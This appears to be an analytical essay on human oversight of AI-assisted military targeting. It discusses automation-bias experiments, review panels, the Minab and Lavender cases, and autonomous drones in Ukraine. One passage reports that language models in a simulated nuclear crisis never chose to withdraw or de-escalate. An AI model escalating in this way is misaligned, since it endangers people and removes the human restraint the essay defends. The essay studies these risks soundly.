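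Groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups to choose the best of several candidates for a student office. Most groups chose well when every member had all the facts, but most chose badly when the researchers divided the best candidate's strengths among the members. They chose badly because they spent little time on facts that only one person had. A panel that includes the right specialist can therefore still fail to learn what that specialist knows.

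An AI system that briefs every panel member can undermine their independence less visibly. A lawyer, an intelligence officer and a weapons specialist might each ask it for a summary suited to their work. The three summaries would look different, but if the system overlooked a note about a school, the note would be missing from all of them. This could happen even if each member checked their summary carefully and did not tend to defer to machines. Using a second AI model would help with mistakes in interpretation, but not with errors from an outdated database that both models used.

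### Sources and dates

Judging by the figures, a panel should first have at least one reviewer use a different source from the others. That reviewer could start with a recent image, a public map or a conversation with someone who has been to the place, and should see the official file only afterwards. In Belgrade, a call to an American diplomat who had visited the embassy might have been enough to catch the error. In Minab, public information showed a school on the site, according to Semafor.

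An intercepted phone call may sometimes be the only evidence that an enemy commander is in a house, and secrecy rules may keep even that from most of the panel. When an identification depends on one source, the file should at least record that, so that nobody mistakes several reviewers' signatures for independent confirmation.

Hamre suggested that each file describe how analysts had located the target, which would take little effort. He wanted stricter standards for office buildings in cities than for large, distinctive structures such as oil refineries. Including the description is a good idea because it shows reviewers which fact to question. It would have helped less at Minab, where planners had the right coordinates but were wrong about what the building was.

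After Belgrade, the government also told its agencies to report whenever a foreign embassy moved, and planned to ask other governments where their facilities were. Embassies are few enough to track this way, but there are far more schools and clinics. Tenet considered it impossible to keep databases current for cities around the world. It is more realistic to check a building's surroundings when someone proposes to attack it.

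A duty to check the age of the data would most directly address the error at Minab. The file could show both the date of the latest image and the date a person last confirmed the building's use. The second date is more important because an analyst can attach a new photograph to an old label without looking closely. Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared recent images with older ones.

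Checking targets this way need not take long. If each comparison takes an hour, 25 analysts working eight hours a day can check 1,000 targets in five days. Most of the first day's targets in Iran were presumably fixed sites that planners had chosen in advance. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit such targets "just isn't the same thing" as responding to an attack without time to plan.

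A rule about dates can still fail if people ignore it. The 2015 American instruction on collateral damage required a waiver for supporting images more than 90 days old, yet the Free Press Journal cites a report that planners in the Minab case used images about seven years old. The current instruction is not public, so it is unclear whether they broke a rule. If commanders did bypass warnings, the warnings should have been harder to bypass. The targeting software could keep a site with expired data off the strike list until a named officer either confirmed its present use or accepted the risk in writing.

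### Disagreement inside the panel

Written judgements protect members from each other's influence. Before the discussion, each member would write down whether to approve the strike, what they were least sure of and where their information came from. The most senior person would speak last. This takes a few minutes and makes a junior officer's doubt harder to overlook. But members who judge independently may still rely on the same data. At Belgrade, the reviewers would probably all have written "approve" independently. The question about sources would have been the most likely to help, because someone might have noticed that every answer relied on the same estimate.

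Some organisations assign one person to argue against a proposal, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who truly disagreed stimulated better thinking in a group than people who had been assigned to disagree. An officer who must object to every target may also become easy to ignore. The role is more useful if the officer does research instead of arguing. The officer could have an hour and an internet connection to look for evidence that a targeted building is a school, a clinic or someone's home, and would report the findings even if they supported the strike.

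Recording dissent helps only if the record reaches the people who decide. The analyst who noticed the changes at Minab recorded them seven years before the strike, but in the wrong system. The officer who doubted the Belgrade target relied on telephone calls, and the people he called understood him differently. Both would have had a better chance of being heard if they could have attached their doubts to the target's file, where every later reviewer and the strike's commander would see them.

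A doubt about what a building is should then pause the strike until a named person answers it. Some doubts will be weak, and officers could use the rule to obstruct strikes they dislike, so a senior officer would need to resolve each doubt within a set time. Delaying a strike on a fixed building usually does little harm. The directorate's headquarters, for example, would almost certainly still have been there the following night. But a mobile rocket launcher might be gone in ten minutes, and an automatic pause could give it time to fire and kill people. For such targets, the commander should hear the doubt immediately and decide whether to wait.

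## What experiments show about people checking machine recommendations

A reviewer can question a recommendation only after noticing that it might be wrong. If reviewers rarely notice, separate sources and written doubts will not help them much. Psychologists have studied this problem for decades in aviation and medicine, and several teams have run experiments with military tasks.

### Two opposite mistakes

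Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). Before the Minab strike, for example, some staff were apparently reassured because Maven did not warn them that intelligence was old.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake: people reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. In their account, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own judgement. The Navy's investigators made a narrower finding, that the ship's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending.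 On either account, the crew might not have fired if they had relied more on the machine.

Following a machine is a bias only when people rely on it more than its accuracy justifies. If an algorithm is right 90% of the time and an officer working alone is right 70% of the time, the officer makes 30 mistakes in 100 decisions by ignoring the algorithm and 10 by always following it.

To tell the two mistakes apart, researchers need a task with a known answer, and they need to control whether the advice is right. Typically, a participant gives an answer, sees the advice and may then change the answer. There are four possible outcomes:

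| | Participant follows the advice | Participant rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |
| Advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |

A good experiment also gives some participants the same advice from a human. If they follow wrong advice as often as the participants advised by a machine, people rely too much on advice in general, not just on advice from machines.

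### Two early experiments

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

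People who knew a moderate amount about AI changed their answers most often after advice from the algorithm. The estimated rate was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge may give people confidence in AI before they learn its limits. But these figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure reliance rather than bias. The researchers could not assign knowledge at random, so people who know a lot about AI may differ in other ways.

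Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much stronger deference. Their participants, 135 in a laboratory and 423 online, saw eight images one at a time for about two-thirds of a second each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

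When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Across all these disagreements, their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second, so they would have done better to ignore the robot. When the robot agreed, their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was random and therefore no evidence that they were right.

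The robot's script included a warning that it could make mistakes, but participants never learned which answers were right, so they could not discover how bad its advice was. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison. They therefore show that uncertain people give a lot of weight to untested advice, but not that they trust machines more than they trust other people.

### Cadets who identified aircraft

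In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the algorithm was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8% of cases and the civilians in 18%. The analysis used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

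This is encouraging, but it does not prove that military education made the difference. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77% in practice, while the civilians scored 52%, about the same as guessing. A clear difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. They could not adjust for survey dates, because they surveyed all the civilians in 2022 and all the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's understanding of AI changed little in between, but ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and many people have since seen a chatbot make a confident mistake. The cadets' result also rests on only 20 errors.

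The study reports that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44% to 45% of trials, and concludes that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. This conclusion is doubtful because the analysis seems to include trials in which the algorithm merely confirmed the cadet's first answer. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine randomly assigned conditions provided AI advice, so about 524 of these trials should have included AI advice, and the analysis includes 516. A cadet who was right, got the same answer from the algorithm and changed nothing would apparently count as having rejected correct advice. The researchers also acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the machine. The study is much better evidence about automation bias than about aversion to algorithms.

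### Soldiers who judged strikes

The largest of these military experiments took place in Israel. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a targeting system the military uses. They tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026).

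In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause high collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

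The result is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers always defer to machines. It is weaker evidence that they would catch a machine's errors, because a person can prefer human advice and still trust software too much. Suppose officers approve 80% of bad targets when an analyst proposes them and 70% when software does. They are more sceptical of the software but still approve most of the bad targets it proposes.

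A smaller Australian study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested a faster decision. Officer cadets watched videos of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers and either used a mouse to shoot or held their fire. Some videos correctly labelled what the stranger was carrying, some labelled it wrongly, and others had no label.

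The labels had no significant effect on the decisions of the 54 cadets in the first round. The researchers suspected that the videos were too clear for anyone to need labels, so they blurred the videos and tested another 27 cadets. They again found no significant effect, but 27 people are too few to rule one out. In one blurred scenario, cadets had an estimated 87% chance of deciding correctly with a wrong label and 70% with no label, and even this difference was not statistically significant.

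The object the stranger carried mattered far more. In one set of clear videos, the estimated chance of a correct decision fell from 94% when he held a rifle to 32% when he held an oddly shaped camera, meaning cadets would usually have shot a man with a camera. The study found no sign that labels helped, although a correct label might have prevented this mistake. Cadets were also very confident in their decisions, even when they were wrong.

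### Advice about values

Some military decisions have no answer that researchers can mark as correct. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of how advice affects such decisions. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot adviser and the rest with a human one. The adviser helped with tasks such as intelligence gathering and target validation. The cadets then had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war.

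The adviser first recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible, which meant sacrificing civilians. About 49% of the cadets with a robot adviser changed their answer, as did 48% of those with a human adviser. The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians even though more soldiers would die. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again.

Neither answer was wrong and the human adviser had as much influence as the robot, so this is not automation bias. It is still a concern for proportionality judgements, because if an officer's view of acceptable civilian harm depends partly on which recommendation came last, whoever designs the software can influence that view. The study had no group that answered the same question three times without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. An officer in a real command centre would also have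 to consider the law, which does not allow commanders to trade civilian lives for soldiers' lives so freely.

None of these experiments used a language model as the adviser, although militaries have begun to put such models into targeting software. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that one reason this is hard to study is that a language model's answer can be partly correct, whereas an aircraft is either friendly or hostile. If a model describes a warehouse accurately but omits the families who moved in last week, an officer who accepts the whole text has followed both good and bad advice. Researchers would have to score each claim and omission separately.

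The experiments also tested people one at a time, so they cannot show whether a panel would catch more of a machine's errors than its best member would alone, or whether its members would reassure one another. Kahn and colleagues suggest team experiments as a next step.

### When people defer

The results are easier to reconcile if people defer mainly when they can't check the advice. Holbrook's participants had to rely on a fading memory, and they usually gave in. The West Point cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, and they rarely switched to a wrong answer. The Australian cadets could see the stranger for themselves, and the labels made no measurable difference.

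Comparisons between studies are risky because the participants and tasks differed in other ways, but there is similar evidence within individual studies. In Holbrook's first experiment, participants who gave in to the robot rated their initial confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who resisted. In the nine-country survey, people who got every practice aircraft right later changed their answers about 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

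This is a problem for targeting because officers usually turn to software when they cannot check the facts themselves. An officer who can see a rocket launcher on live video has little need of a recommendation, but one trying to identify a target from patterns in millions of phone records needs the software badly and has almost no way to test the name it produces.

Time pressure probably makes deference worse, but these experiments are only weak evidence for that. In the nine-country survey, participants changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds both gave them less time and obscured the aircraft more. No participant had an hour to study the evidence, so the results cannot show how much a longer review would help.

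Claims about testing also influence people. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" than when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-judged trust, but the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The cadets had no way to know this, and a manufacturer's false claim of testing might have influenced them just as much.

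Good performance can create a similar problem. In a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose software makes 10 mistakes in 100 recommendations, and an officer catches 6. The developers then improve it until it makes only 2, and the officer, who now rarely sees a mistake, catches neither. Uncaught mistakes fall from 4 to 2, so the improvement is worth having. But the human check no longer prevents any mistakes, even though the officer still signs every recommendation.

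### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system accidentally shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and, later, a US Navy F/A-18. Three airmen died. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to both human and machine failures. The Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friend from foe failed, and units had made a practice of defaulting to automated settings.

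In 2004, the British defence ministry published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado accident. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the aircraft did not return the signal that would have identified it as friendly. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had focused on generic threats instead of false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

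The crew had formal control, because they could have refused to fire and the refusal would have taken effect. But they had little information beyond the computer's output, little time, and no training in how the machine went wrong. Their choice therefore failed three of the five tests of a real decision.

The crew were doing roughly what the army had taught them to do, which is different from automation bias. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction. If official procedures tell people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior people who wrote the procedures. They apply similar reasoning to Israel's Lavender system, arguing that early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong and that its use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

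An experiment with volunteers who are free to ignore the machine cannot measure the effect of such orders. Different training, a link to other radars or a rule against automatic settings near friendly air routes could have saved the Tornado, while better individual judgement might not have.

### From the laboratory to war

The most obvious weakness of these experiments is their low stakes. The West Point cadets earned a bonus of 0.1% of their course marks for taking part, and no lives depended on their answers. Real stakes might make people more careful. The Israeli participants were most sceptical of software when a strike would harm many civilians, and Holbrook's participants were less willing to reverse an answer of "civilian" than an answer of "enemy". But fear and exhaustion could have the opposite effect, and none of these experiments reproduced either.

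The simple images may also make people look better at checking than they are. A cadet can compare a wing with a drawing, but nobody can confirm from a single picture that a man belongs to an armed group. The Holbrook task, in which participants could not verify the answer, may be closer to that decision, although it looks much less like military work.

The error rate is a less obvious difference. In both the aircraft and robot experiments, the advice was no better than chance, and no armed force would knowingly buy such a system. If Lyell and Coiera are right about consistently accurate systems, an officer who has seen a thousand good recommendations will probably check the next one less carefully than a cadet who sees ten. But the officer may also learn over several months where the software tends to fail, which no cadet could do in 12 minutes.

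Participants in the aircraft experiments also saw the options they had to choose between. The experiments therefore could not detect a failure described in a War on the Rocks article, in which software presents a single "best" target and filters out the alternatives before the commander sees them. Nor could they measure errors of omission, because participants could change their answer only after receiving advice.

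The findings are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often officers will accept a bad target in war. They are more useful for comparing conditions, such as when officers can verify a recommendation and when they cannot. They also suggest that people do not reliably catch a machine's errors, but do not approve everything it proposes either.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the main remedies for overreliance into two groups. Some make people weigh the evidence for themselves, and others help people understand the system and how reliable it is.

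Remedies of the first kind include cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people must think before they accept an answer. Software might hide its recommendation for a minute, or show it only when the user asks. Holbrook and colleagues recommend trying this for decisions about force. They cite an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, in which cognitive forcing reduced overreliance when people planned healthy meals. No experiment described here has tested it on targeting.

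A simple version of the same idea is to ask officers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Participants in the aircraft and robot experiments all did this, but the researchers did not compare them with people who saw the advice first. The practice may well help, because it at least reveals when the officer's judgement differs from the machine's. It is clearly not enough alone, since Holbrook's participants abandoned their recorded answers in most cases where the robot's answer differed.

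An officer's first judgement may also be less independent than it looks. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants who had worked with a biased AI system kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. An officer who has spent a year with a targeting program may have learned its mistakes too. The first judgement should therefore sometimes come from someone who has not used the program.

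The Israeli study directly tested explanations, which belong to the second group, in a military setting. When participants received more detailed information, they were as willing to act on software as on human officers. According to the abstract, the added detail also led to more thoughtful evaluation. An explanation that makes people more willing to approve strikes is useful if the software is right, but dangerous unless it also helps them reject bad strikes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI, and that the most effective designs encourage people to verify the output independently. An explanation should therefore direct the officer to the original image or report, with its date, instead of only listing the reasons for a high score.

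The West Point results indirectly support training, but cadets were not randomly assigned to receive it. In the nine-country survey, people with moderate knowledge of AI relied on it most, so a one-day course that demonstrates what the software can do might make officers trust it more without teaching them when to doubt it.

*AI for Military Decision Making*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, recommends formal examinations for operators involved in lethal operations, regular certification of their units, and a "responsible AI" officer in each unit. These proposals are sensible, but their value would depend on the details. An examination that gave operators 50 machine recommendations, including 5 bad ones, would show whether they can find the errors. Asking them to list a program's weaknesses would make the examination easy to pass and reveal little.

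Armed forces could use such examinations to test the remedies as well as the officers. Half the officers would record their own judgement before seeing the software's recommendation, and the other half would see the recommendation first. If recording a judgement first cut the share of bad recommendations that officers accept from 20% to 10%, researchers would need about 200 bad recommendations in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With 5 bad recommendations per officer, each group would need somewhat more than 40 officers, because one officer's answers tend to resemble each other. Researchers should also count how many good recommendations each group rejects, since officers could catch every bad recommendation by rejecting all recommendations.

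## Speed, scale and lost communications

Every check on a target takes time, and some officials argue that armed forces will not have that time in future wars. Their case for taking people out of the loop has four premises:

1. The side that decides faster wins.
2. Human approval is slow.
3. When an enemy jams the radio link to a weapon, nobody can approve its attack.
4. Rivals will not wait for human approval.

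If all four are true, a force that requires human approval for each attack will lose to one that does not. According to Bloomberg News, the American targeting doctrine of April 2026 states that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

The premises fit some attacks much better than others. The crew of a ship under missile attack have seconds to respond, while the planners of an air campaign may have months to plan. A drone that loses its link just before impact may already be flying at a target that a person chose.

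### When a faster decision helps

The need for speed is clearest in missile defence. If a missile flies at 300 metres per second and a ship's radar detects it 24 kilometres away, it will arrive in 80 seconds. If the ship's gun can hit it only in the last 1,500 metres, the gun has five seconds to do so. An operator who takes those five seconds to read the screen and press a button leaves no time to fire, and a second missile may be close behind, so requiring approval of each shot could lead to the loss of the ship.

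The need for speed is a good argument for automatic defences, which navies have had for decades. It is a weak argument for automatic attacks on land, because a missile racing towards a ship is easy to tell from a civilian object, while a military building is harder to tell from a civilian one.

People who make the general claim about speed often refer to the "OODA loop", in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts. ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, accepts that the side that completes this loop faster has an advantage. But removing human approval helps only if approval is what holds up the attack. Suppose six hours pass between the first sighting of an enemy headquarters and the bomb's impact, mostly because analysts must study the building and an aircraft must fly there. A 15-minute review takes about 4% of that time, and skipping it gains almost nothing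 if the headquarters stays where it is. But a rocket launcher that will drive away in ten minutes would escape during the same review.

Davidovic argues that processing and combining data is a central limit on speed in battle. Software that speeds up this work could leave people with more time to decide. If it cut the headquarters' analysis from four hours to one, the commander could spend an extra hour checking the target and still strike two hours earlier. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, likewise recognise that faster decisions might bring humanitarian as well as military benefits. Whether faster decisions bring both depends on how commanders use the time they save, because they could also use it to attack more targets.

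### How many targets a panel can review

Suppose a force plans to attack 1,000 targets a day, roughly the pace of the first day of American strikes on Iran, and a six-person panel spends 15 minutes on each. The reviews would take 250 panel-hours a day. If each panel worked eight hours a day, the force would need 32 panels with 192 specialists, including 32 lawyers if each panel has one.

If the force sends only the hardest 5% of cases to a panel, the workload drops to 50 targets and 12.5 panel-hours. One panel can handle that in a day if two sets of members work in shifts.

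The other 950 targets then depend on the person or system that sorts them. If the sorting wrongly clears 1% of them, about ten hard cases a day go ahead without the panel seeing them, or nearly 300 over a 30-day campaign. Even if all 50 of the reserved cases are hard, the sorting has missed about one hard case in six.

A quick check by one officer could catch some of these. Four officers working eight-hour shifts could spend two minutes on each of the 950 targets, enough to notice that a photograph is old or that a map shows a clinic next door. If they recognised half of the hard cases, the panel would need a little over an hour more each day to review them.

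| Review of 1,000 targets a day | Person-hours | Hard cases the panel never sees |
|---|---|---|
| Panel reviews every target for 15 minutes | 1,500 | None |
| Panel reviews only the reserved 5% | 75 | About 10 |
| The same, plus two minutes by one officer on each of the rest | About 115 | About 5 |
| One officer spends 20 seconds on each target, with no panel | About 6 | All |

The calculation treats the number of targets as fixed, but the attacker chooses that number in a planned campaign. One panel working eight hours a day could review 1,000 buildings in 32 days, and staff could check for recent changes shortly before the attack. Premise 2 is therefore weak for an opening strike on fixed sites, but it becomes stronger once the war has begun and intelligence staff find new targets every day. A force that cannot review them all must add reviewers, accept more mistakes or strike fewer targets,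 and striking fewer may give the enemy more time to fight.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In the 2024 reports about Lavender, an Israeli intelligence officer described approving targets at a pace of 20 seconds each. At that pace, one officer can approve 1,000 targets in a single shift, which a busy headquarters might find attractive. According to Utrecht University, the reports drew on six intelligence officers, and Lavender had identified 37,000 potential human targets at its peak.

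Anonymous sources cited by Fortune (2024) said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics of a militant they matched. They also said that intelligence staff knew the system was only 90% accurate. If that rate applied to all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 of them were not militants. Fortune could not verify the sources' claims.

The Israeli military denies much of this. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. A longer statement by the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, describes three human steps: a trained analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides on the strike after assessing the expected civilian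 harm. Under these rules, being listed in the database cannot be the only reason to attack someone.

The two accounts contradict each other about whether the software rated people as likely militants. They may conflict less than they seem to about the checks, because the IDF mostly describes its rules, while the officers described what they did. An analyst could formally follow a rule to examine each target and still finish in 20 seconds. Neither IDF statement gives the time analysts actually spent. Records of when each analyst opened and approved a file would help settle this, but outsiders do not have them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, acknowledges that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the systems, but concludes that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

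A legal minimum decision time could rule out the fastest approvals. ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exemptions for urgent defences and waivers for commanders. This would stop a machine from firing before anyone could react, but it would not ensure good decisions, since an officer could still approve 1,000 targets in 83 minutes. A useful minimum would have to be much longer for planned strikes on people or buildings.

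### The first day in Iran

The Washington Post reported that American forces used Anthropic's chatbot, which runs inside the Maven platform, to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, according to Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*. "Identify" may overstate its role, since The New York Times reported that the chatbot did not directly create targets.

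Maven also drafts legal justifications for strikes, according to a Military Times report cited in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, an article by the British campaign group Drone Wars. This could save legal advisers writing time, but an adviser who starts with a finished argument for a strike may look less hard for reasons against it. A safer tool would list the facts that the adviser must confirm and leave the conclusion blank.

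None of these accounts gives the time people spent on each target, so we cannot tell from them how many targets had a real review. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, argue that precision is meaningless if the volume and speed of targeting leave no time to catch identification errors. The strike on the school at Minab supports their point, since the missiles hit the building they were aimed at.

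Even where officers do get time, it may be very short. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, considers strikes in which AI has written the recommendation and the whole cycle takes less than 90 seconds, about the time most people need to read a page. It finds that published Australian doctrine does not yet state what standard a commander must meet for these strikes.

### Drones that lose their link

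ARI considers lost communications the strongest case for autonomy, because a drone that needs instructions is useless when it cannot receive them. Both armies in Ukraine jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target, according to the Hindustan Times article *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

But a person can usually still choose the target before jamming cuts the link. In what soldiers call last-mile autonomy, an operator picks a target on the video feed, and software steers the drone through the last seconds even if the link fails. In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry tested drones that had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot's help. At 90 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 20 seconds, which leaves little time for the situation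 to change after a person has chosen that particular vehicle.

Both sides now use last-mile autonomy routinely. The Ukrainian ministry reported that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and that a human decides when to use the technology. One Ukrainian company sells such a module from $150 and advertises that the module makes drones two to five times as likely to hit their targets. Armies also have links that are harder to jam. Russia flies drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, and uses networks in which nearby drones relay each other's signals.

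Other drones do search for targets. Ukraine's Saker Scout looks for infantry and 47 preset categories of military equipment, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. Infantry are the most worrying category because the software would have to detect when a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender, whereas a tank is nearly always a military object.

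### The drone at the petrol station

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Operators had launched it and about five others towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. The drones had no radio link, and software chose what to hit, most likely the station's propane tanks. One drone missed and exploded against an apartment building, near people sheltering there.

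Ukrainian investigators found no antennas that would have let an operator control the drones. They also found an unencrypted Nvidia computer containing images of the terrain and code that specified what to attack. The investigators had an interest in the result, but their physical evidence is specific. Nvidia confirmed that photographs of the recovered hardware showed its product, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but resellers do, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians.

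Jamming does not justify the way this drone worked. A propane tank stays in one place, so the operators could have picked one on a satellite image before launch and programmed the drone to attack only that tank. People had also chosen to send explosives to a petrol station in a city and to train software to look for propane tanks. They therefore bear much of the responsibility, because of decisions they made before launch.

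A pilot might also have missed. But a pilot who saw people on the video could have turned away, a possibility that the Austrian colonel Markus Reisner raises in *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*. Residents have since hung slanting plastic sheets over gas tanks to hide their shape from the drones' cameras. This may protect the tanks, but a drone that fails to find one might attack something that looks similar.

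Jamming can also mislead the software that replaces the pilot. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia, a NATO member. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military was considering another theory, that drones meant for a Russian oil facility had locked on to the Latvian one by mistake, possibly because of jamming.

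### What rivals do, and what Britain has decided

Al Carns, the British armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". He said a force must be able to take the human out of the loop when required.

Readers could easily mistake the headline of the newspaper's 30 May 2026 article for a change of policy. The article reports that some officials want human involvement to be optional, and that Carns thought machines might make targeting decisions in exceptional circumstances. Carns insisted that this was consistent with existing policy. He may be right, because the 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" and does not require a person to approve each attack. In 2024, however, Britain told the United Nations that it did not intend to develop weapons that operate without such involvement.

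The British government began a review of its rules for uncrewed and autonomous systems in February 2026. The requirement for human involvement seems to have survived so far. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports that Luke Pollard, the defence readiness minister, reaffirmed it in a recent answer to Parliament. Britain nevertheless plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030, and in August it agreed a deal to train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026).

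Rivals' behaviour is a good reason to build defences against autonomous weapons, but a weaker reason to copy them. If an enemy stops reviewing planned strikes, it will probably hit more of the wrong buildings, which does little to help it win. Dropping human review could help an enemy more when it uses large numbers of drones. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling a swarm of more than 200. If each drone found a target within the same ten minutes, the soldier would have about three seconds to approve each attack. The broadcast described drones that plan their own flight paths when jammed, which is different from choosing whom to attack.

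Küsters and Conradie argue that Western limits are strategically defensible only if countries can verify that others accept them too. This concern is reasonable for limits that might cause a country to lose a battle, such as a ban on all drones that find their own targets. It applies much less to a 15-minute review before a strike on a building that planners have studied for a month, because the delay is a small disadvantage and the review protects the people next door whatever the enemy does.

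Faster decisions on both sides are also dangerous. If two rivals each cut their decisions from ten minutes to one, neither gains a lead, but both have less time to recognise a false alarm. Küsters and Conradie cite a simulated nuclear crisis in which three language models never chose to withdraw or accommodate the other side, even under acute pressure. Newer models may behave differently, and a simulation differs from a real war, but the result is a reason to keep a slow human decision wherever a mistake could start or widen a conflict.

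### American doctrine and a new command

The April 2026 doctrine argues for speed but warns against relying too much on AI "without human oversight". It holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. It calls for clear ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not provide them.

The Pentagon says a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This statement describes current practice, so it does not contradict the doctrine, which envisions a future in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. It also does not specify which decisions are critical. The Pentagon further says that its AI does not select and attack targets by itself. The Phalanx gun can already do so, which means the claim is accurate only if the gun does not count as AI. That reading is defensible, since ARI describes such older systems as following fixed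 if-then rules, but many people would not guess it from the Pentagon's statement.

The rules on autonomous weapons may also change. President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09, and a week later US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks that a rushed revision would pose to American and allied forces. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if the new text shortened testing or limited human judgement.

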